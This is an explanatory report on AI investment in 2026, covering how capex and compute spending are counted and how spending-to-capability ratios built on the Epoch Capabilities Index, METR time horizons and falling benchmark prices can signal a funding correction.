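# Spending-to-capability ratios as signs of an AI investment correction, and what a correction would mean for safety

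## Who pays for AI, how the spending is counted, and what a correction is

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the specialised chips and large data centres that run them. A spending-to-capability ratio divides AI spending, or its growth, by a measured gain in what AI models can do. If the ratio keeps rising, each further gain costs more than the last, and investors may at some point stop paying. A sharp fall in investment would affect more people than shareholders, because the same money pays for research on making AI systems safe. It could also change how AI companies compete, which models they give away and how governments regulate them.

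In late 2026 investors had reasons for both confidence and alarm. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) used earnings releases and calls to calculate that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta (Facebook's owner) and SpaceX (which includes the AI company xAI) planned to invest up to $828 billion that year. Models were improving fast. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults could pick out AI-made images about 71% of the time when the images came from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when they came from models released since 2025. Demand was also strong. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that customers were "gobbling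 it up" almost as fast as the company installed new capacity. Yet on October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about the spending.

### The path of a dollar

An AI developer is a company that trains its own advanced models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total spending for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's own projections. About $4.1 billion of that went to compute (computing work, measured in operations or dollars) for research and development, and about $2.7 billion went to compute for inference, which means running finished models for users. If an investor pays $1 for newly issued Anthropic shares and the company divides it the same way, 42 cents go to research compute, 28 cents to inference, and 30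 cents to staff and everything else.

So 70 cents of the investor's dollar go on compute, and most of that leaves the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that some developers mainly rent their compute. They rent it from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that own much of the world's data-centre capacity, and from neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them. Suppose these cloud companies put all 70 cents into new data centres. Alphabet told investors that servers and networking equipment take about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, put the share of short-lived assets, mainly processors, at about three quarters (reported in 陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese news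 story on the company's results). At those rates, roughly 50 cents reach the makers of chips and servers.

Each party enters the money in its own books. The investor records $1.00, the developer 70 cents of compute costs, the cloud company 70 cents of investment and the hardware makers 50 cents of sales. Each entry is correct, but adding them up gives $2.90 for the $1.00 invested.

In practice, lenders and cloud companies often pay first, and the developer pays rent later. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized sales were less than $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing that construction, much of it in place before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. Adding the loans to the announced plan would count the same construction twice, for a total of about $100 billion.

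A cloud company that buys shares in an AI developer may also get some of the money back as rent for computing capacity. Amazon, for example, is both a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier to it, and Anthropic has committed to using up to five gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip (Sirois, *Here's What to Expect From AI's Two Biggest 2026 Spenders in 2027*, 2026). These investments affect reported profits too. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that net income for the September quarter grew by 32%, but by only 18% once the company removed the effect of its investment in OpenAI.

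One way to avoid counting the same dollar twice is to measure spending at a single point on its path. Hardware purchases give the total spent on new capacity, while hardware use gives the cost of building and running a developer's models. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use take the second approach and cover what each developer uses, whoever owns the machines. Counting purchases still requires care, because some chips are made for sale and have not yet been bought. Alphabet, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and now sells complete TPU systems. Chips awaiting sale are part of its inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). They count as investment only when a customer installs them, and then on the customer's books.

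### What the largest companies plan to invest in 2026

The most widely quoted totals measure capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The company charges this cost against profit over several years. Fitzgerald, who tracks these figures every quarter, collected the companies' forecasts for 2026 as they changed over the year.

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
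|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The companies' statements support the October column. Jassy repeated the $220 billion figure to investors on October 29. Alphabet reported purchases of $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion in the first three quarters, which leaves $63–73 billion for the fourth. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the $135–145 billion range from Meta's third-quarter report, and the $130–145 billion range that Meta (2026) published in July matches the earlier column. Hood gave about $170 billion for Microsoft. The four companies had together spent over $515 billion by the end of September.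 To meet their plans, they need to spend $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third, which was a record.

Other published totals differ because they count spending differently. The $828 billion figure uses the top of each range and includes as much as $88 billion from SpaceX. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion by the data company FactSet, which includes customers' prepayments and finance leases (long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases). Meta counts its repayments on such leases as capex. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers cash spending, while the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald reports for its third quarter also includes finance leases.

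None of these totals is an exact measure of AI spending. Amazon's plan includes robots and satellites, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of that $78.7 billion, or about 65%. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the money pays for future capacity and for keeping existing systems running. The totals also leave out some AI spending. Meta will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, leaving about $33 billion to its partners, and will then lease the finished buildings. The four-company count excludes the neoclouds and China's technology companies.

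For years these companies could pay for their data centres with cash from advertising, software and online shopping, but that is changing. The four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company raised $28.7 billion by selling notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion by selling new shares. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months was minus $42.4 billion. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) traces this to a $94.8 billion rise in purchases of property and equipment, which Amazon attributed mainly to AI. Lenders and new shareholders are thus funding a growing part of the spending, and they can refuse to provide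 more.

### Capex, depreciation, compute spending and the cost of a training run

The common measures of AI spending can give very different figures for the same servers. For example, a cloud company buys servers for $6 million and expects them to last six years, as Alphabet generally assumes for its own. It rents them to an AI developer for $2.2 million a year. Before power and staff costs, the rent repays the purchase price in 2.7 years, which is consistent with Jassy's remark, quoted by Sirois, that servers "take a little less than three years to break even".

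| Measure | Who records it | First year | Six years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | Cloud company | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Depreciation | Cloud company | $1.0m | $6.0m |
| Compute spending | AI developer | $2.2m | $13.2m |

Depreciation is the share of an asset's price that a company charges against its profit each year. An analyst who adds capex to compute spending gets $19.2 million over the six years, but this total counts the price of the servers twice, because the developer's rent already covers it.

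The gap between capex and depreciation explains how Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in net income in a quarter when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion in depreciation. The rest of the cost will reduce its profits later. Suppose 65% of the quarter's purchases are servers that last six years, and the other 35% last between seven and forty years, the range Alphabet gives for its data centres. The quarter's spending would then add $1.5–2.0 billion to depreciation in each quarter for about six years. If newer chips made the servers obsolete after three years, the yearly charge for them would double.

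Compute spending is the better measure for a developer. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's figure for all of 2023 was $433 million. The estimate is also given as "close to $40 billion" a year, which is the quarterly figure multiplied by four. If spending grew at a steady fourfold rate, Anthropic spent about $26 billion over the four quarters ending with that one. Epoch AI (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute during 2026.

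A single training run, the computation that produces a model, costs less still. Its cost can be estimated by dividing the number of operations by the speed of the chips and multiplying by the hourly rent. For example, a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. Developers also pay for experiments and trial runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that these cost more than the final run. A ratio based on the cost of the final run therefore makes progress look much cheaper than one based on all research compute, even for the same model.

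### From payment to trained model

Years can pass between the first payment for a data centre and the release of a model trained in it. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) includes remarks by Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that customers secure land, power and the building shell two to three years ahead. Once the chips arrive, they may wait for electricity. Sterling cites press reports of internal Amazon emails containing a forecast that the company would hold about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment awaiting final installation, with about $3 billion more arriving each month. Amazon called staging hardware near its sites "best practice".

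Epoch AI allowed one or two quarters between a chip's delivery and its first use when it estimated how much of the world's AI compute was in use at the end of 2025. It also matches each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because developers use the compute for a model several months before they release it. Together, these allowances put six to nine months between the delivery of a chip and the release of a model it helped to train, and the land may have been paid for two years before that.

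The delay distorts any ratio that divides this year's capex by this year's gain in capability. If spending grows by a factor *g* each year and models reflect the spending of *L* years earlier, the same-year ratio overstates the true one by a factor of *g* to the power *L*. The four largest companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. At that growth rate, a one-year delay makes the ratio 1.84 times the true one, and a two-year delay makes it about 3.4 times the true one. If spending then stopped growing, a ratio with a one-year delay would fall by nearly half within a year because the models paid for earlier would still be arriving, so returns would appear to improve just as investment stalled.

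Much of the capex also goes to things other than training better models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or up to 5 percentage points more if the total includes what cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and they divide their chips among their AI laboratories, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Inference also takes a large share of a developer's compute spending, as Anthropic's 2025 spending shows. A chip that serves customers earns revenue that may pay for later research, and its owner can often move it to research work, but while it serves customers it does not make the next model more capable. A company that doubles its data centres to meet demand for an existing model will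 therefore have a worse spending-to-capability ratio, even though it may be in excellent financial health.

### Bubble and correction

A bubble is a price, or a level of investment, that plausible future earnings cannot justify, but investors disagree about which earnings are plausible. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue was running at $184 billion a year, and Jassy believes it can reach $1 trillion in five to ten years. That would require growth of about 18% a year over ten years, or about 40% a year over five, which is the rate AWS has just achieved. An investor who expects 40% growth will consider $220 billion of capex sound, while one who expects growth to drop to 10% will call it a bubble, and in 2026 neither can prove the other wrong. Many investors instead use the capex-to-revenue ratio, which divides a year's AI investment by the revenue from AI products, such as the $105 billion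 a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached by August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

A funding correction is a large and lasting fall in the money available to AI, whether or not a bubble came before it. A rise in interest rates, a new law or a long shortage of electricity could cause one even if every data centre was on course to repay its cost. A bubble can also last for years without a correction, as long as lenders and shareholders keep supplying money.

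Share prices can fall without a fall in investment. In the week of the October losses, Amazon kept its plan for 2026 and said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet told investors to expect a significant increase. Microsoft did reduce its forecast by $5 billion that week because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its shares rose 2.9% in after-hours trading. Share prices start to matter for investment when a company has to sell new shares to pay for its chips, as Alphabet did, because a lower price raises less money per share.

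Investment can also fall steeply without any fall in the use of AI. In the example of the $6 million servers, suppose the developer doubles its rent in the second year, so the cloud company buys a second set of servers. If the developer's needs then stay level, the cloud company has no reason to buy more until the first set wears out. Its capex drops from $6 million to zero while its rental income stays at the higher level. The amount of computing equipment in use changes much more slowly than capex. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was about six times its depreciation, so it could cut its purchases by four fifths and still add more equipment than wears out, as measured by depreciation.

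## Three ways to set spending against measured capability

A spending-to-capability ratio needs a number for capability, which usually comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that many models attempt. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI explains that bad and very bad models both score near 0%, good and excellent models both score near 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to 100%. Two measures cover a longer period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale, and the time horizon grades tasks by how long people take to do them.

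### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI introduced the index in October 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *score* is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

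On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts a score of 23% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023, capability 1.60) and 88% for GPT-5 (released in August 2025, capability 2.65). A model with a capability of 3.5 would score 98.9%, and one with a capability of 4.5 would score 99.9%. The step from 3.5 to 4.5 is about as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it adds only one percentage point on this benchmark.

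Using only benchmark scores, the researchers estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. They chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, because other models were tested on both.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. The researchers fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 published points.

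Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points. Progress has since sped up. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 154 in November 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. The 20-point gain exceeded what Epoch AI's earlier trend for reasoning models implied. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, roughly when developers began to build them.

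A gain measured over one year is noisy. The record was 150 until November 18, 2025, so moving the starting date back by a week raises the year's gain from 20 points to 24. The individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, and its interval for GPT-4 was 18 points wide. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a November revision to the method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The 154 comes from before that revision and the 174 from after it, so the new method may account for part of the difference.

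Perfect scores cause a further problem. No finite capability corresponds to a perfect score on the S-curve, so the analyst has to replace 100% with something slightly lower. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises the revised index for its dependence on that choice. On a single benchmark with a slope of 3, treating a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 0.77 units, or about 18 points. The effect on the whole index is smaller because other benchmarks also count, but it grows as more benchmarks saturate.

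The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A developer that moves its money from images to code may therefore gain few points on the index even though its models improve a great deal at what its customers pay for.

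### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series. An explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the calculation in three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and finally they find the task length at which the chance is 50%. METR's original analysis assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time, which gives

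chance of success = σ(β(ln H − ln t))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the equation behind the ECI, with ln H as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has a 50% chance on a 27-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of 6.75 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, which show horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours.

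Time horizons also saturate. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its horizon lies beyond the longest one, and researchers have to extrapolate. The November update added much longer tasks.

The human times are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A ratio that uses the horizon's growth is therefore much more reliable than one that uses its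 level.

Growth in time horizons can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI models, while outside that range difficulty did rise roughly in line with the logarithm. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025, so part of the earlier growth was unusually easy. An analyst who compares 2024 with 2026 could mistake the end of that easy growth for a fall in the return on spending.

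Both measures rely on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and reinforcement learning, or training by reward, works well. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

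*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The company figures cover messier work, so they need not match a benchmark, and a constant factor would cancel out of a ratio that uses growth. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, each extra dollar is buying less useful ability than the benchmarks imply.

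### Dollars per point, elasticity and the price of a fixed score

The simplest ratio is dollars per index point, which is the money spent in a period divided by the ECI points gained in that period. It is easy to calculate, and people can compare it from year to year without knowing the mathematics of the index.

Capability elasticity is the percentage gain in a capability measure that goes with a one per cent rise in spending or compute. When both grow by large factors, the calculation uses logarithms:

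elasticity = ln(growth factor of capability) / ln(growth factor of spending)

An elasticity of 1 means that capability grows in proportion to spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending has to quadruple for capability to double.

This calculation works only with a measure that has a true zero, such as the time horizon. The ECI's zero is arbitrary. A rise from 154 to 174 is an increase of 13%, but if Epoch AI had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0 points instead of 130, the same rise would be from 24 to 44, or 83%. Analysts using the ECI can instead count points gained per doubling of spending, which does not depend on where the zero is.

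The price of a fixed score is what a customer pays to run a model that reaches a given benchmark score. This ratio leaves out the cost of developing the model, except what the developer recovers through its prices.

### How fast the price of a fixed score is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

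The rate varied with the kind of task and with how long ago a model first reached the score. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The price of reaching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a longer analysis of data since 2023.

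Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a lower figure by a different route. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the whole test. The researchers then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

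ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), undoes the S-curve that links capability to scores. β₂ is the rate at which price changes over time for models of equal performance. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
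| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The researchers summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the data for software are consistent with no fall. This matters because coding is one of the main things AI developers sell. When the researchers included every model, the falls were smaller, at 3.8-fold for science, 7.0-fold for mathematics and 1.6-fold for software.

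Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of scores and prices. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which fits Roodman and Bye's finding that new levels of performance get cheaper fastest. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it used the price per token, which falls faster than the price per answer because newer models use many more tokens to answer a question.

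Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the cost of the best score rises tenfold. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant.

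The price of a fixed score is a poor early warning of a correction, partly because investors' money can lower it. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make losses, so some of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. If so, the ratio would look best when funding was most generous, and it could get worse after a correction just because developers had to charge what their models cost to run. Prices could also keep falling for years after the best models stopped improving, as competitors caught up. The average rate of decline would slow, though, because no new scores would be entering the early period of 75-fold falls.

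### One year, three readings

Anthropic's compute spending can be used to calculate all three ratios for the same period. At fourfold growth a year, the estimated $26 billion for the four quarters to September 2026 implies about $6.5 billion for the four quarters before that. Suppose the ECI gained 20 points each year, and the time horizon rose from 2.7 hours at the end of the first year to 27 hours at the end of the second.

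| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $6.5bn | $26bn | 4 times |
| ECI points gained | 20 | 20 | none |
| Dollars per point | $325m | $1.3bn | 4 times |
| Time horizon | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 10 times |
| Dollars per hour of horizon | $2.4bn | $0.96bn | down 60% |

The elasticity is ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7. The price of a fixed score falls 13-fold over the same year. An investor who looks only at dollars per point would conclude that progress is becoming unaffordable, but one who looks at the time horizon would conclude that it is getting cheaper.

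The two conflict because of the scale. If the index gains the same number of points each year, dollars per point rise exactly as fast as spending, whether the gain is 5 points a year or 50. The fourfold rise in the table therefore reflects how fast Anthropic's spending grew.

An index point also stands for more hours of work at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Ho and colleagues compared the index with METR's figures, fitting a line to about 60% of the models and using the rest to check it. The index tracked the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, which means that it accounted for 85% of the variation. Their formula is

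time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On the published scale, each 4.5-point gain doubles the time horizon, whether from 1 hour to 2 or from 16 to 32. A steady price per point would therefore mean that every doubling costs the same. Few technologies improve at a constant cost per doubling, so rising dollars per point are not in themselves a reason for alarm.

The formula fits the latest year less well. It converts a gain of 20 points into a 22-fold rise in the horizon, but METR measured a rise of about tenfold. Fable 5.2 may be above the trend, or the new version of the index may not match the old one. With a 22-fold rise, the elasticity would be 2.2 instead of 1.7.

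A falling elasticity would mean that the same proportional increase in spending was producing a smaller proportional gain in horizon. Suppose spending quadruples again in the third year, to $104 billion. If the horizon reaches 270 hours, the elasticity stays at 1.7. If the horizon only doubles, to 54 hours, the elasticity drops to 0.5, and the cost per hour of horizon doubles from $0.96 billion to $1.9 billion. Dollars per point would rise in both cases, so the direction of that ratio would not distinguish them.

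Small changes in elasticity mean little. A doubling time 10% shorter than 3.6 months raises the figure to 1.9, and one 10% longer lowers it to 1.5. Using OpenAI's slower spending growth of about threefold a year would give 2.1. The calculation also attributes all progress to spending, including progress from better algorithms. The delay between spending and new models distorts the figure too. If spending grew by only 10% while models already in development tripled the horizon, the elasticity would be 11.5.

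### Matching the spending to the models

The example imperfectly matches one company's total spending with the best model from any company. Google DeepMind held the ECI record at the start of the latest year and Anthropic held it at the end. Anthropic's own best model rose from 134 in October 2024 to 150 in November 2025 and 174 in November 2026, gains of 16 and then 24 points. By that measure, its spending per point rose about 2.6-fold, from roughly $410 million to $1.1 billion, instead of 4-fold.

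Other evidence supports the view that Anthropic sped up. METR had access to the company's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the doubling rests on the index and how much on internal data.

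Anthropic's total also includes the cost of serving customers. Developers learn from one another's published research and released models, so one company's gain may partly reflect another's spending. Using the whole industry's spending would avoid that problem but include data centres that have little to do with advanced models. Comparing the 84% rise in the four largest companies' capex with a tenfold rise in the time horizon gives an elasticity of 3.8, more than twice the figure for Anthropic's compute. A better match would be one developer's spending on research compute against the scores of its own models, though outsiders can only estimate that spending.

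## How much of the progress is bought by spending

The calculation behind Anthropic's elasticity of 1.7 assumes that all of the latest year's gain in the time horizon came from the company's spending. Some of the gain came from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let a model reach the same capability with less compute, and developers might have found some of those improvements on a smaller budget. Anyone worried about a correction needs to know how much progress would be lost if spending slowed, but that can't be estimated from the ratio of past spending to past gains without a theory of how the two are connected.

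### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply such a theory. It starts from this equation:

H = F(A × T)

*H* is the time horizon, *T* is the compute used to train the model, and *A* is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. Doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling *T*. The function *F* converts the product of *A* and *T*, known as effective compute, into a horizon.

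A further equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly improvement in A = k × A^(1−q) × E^p

*E* is experimental compute, the compute used to try out ideas, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* sets how much extra experiments help, and *q* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives its growth rate, k × E^p / A^q. If *E* grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of *A* becomes constant only when A^q grows as fast as E^p. Algorithms then improve at p/q times the growth rate of experimental compute. The researchers estimate that this adjustment takes only months because compute has been growing so fast.

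If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into one:

growth of H = γ × (1 + p/q) × growth of research compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a quadrupling counts as twice a doubling. γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ is constant because both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

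They estimate γ at about 0.454 and, in an appendix, take p/q to be about 0.95 for OpenAI. If research compute quadruples in a year, larger training runs multiply the horizon by 1.9, and algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient, which multiplies it by another 1.8. The horizon therefore grows 3.4-fold, doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.85 and takes almost 14 months to double. Algorithms contribute about half of the gain in both cases, but that half also depends on the growth of compute.

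The model does not include staff as an input. When the researchers added staff and assumed that OpenAI's kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. The researchers say their forecasts would hold only until such a loop began.

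### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a chart of log horizon against log training compute should show a straight line for models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

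The researchers fitted one slope to all 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its largest Llama on the same text as the smallest, which uses compute inefficiently at that size. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the amount an efficient run would have needed, the R² rose to 0.949.

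The fit covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute but only two model families. Neither is a family of reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since 2024. The fit also measures only the direct effect of larger training runs. It does not test whether experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve, which is the assumption that makes all progress depend on money. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

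### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press. Compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, models reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period.

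Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. A curve that lets γ fall as compute grows fit the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

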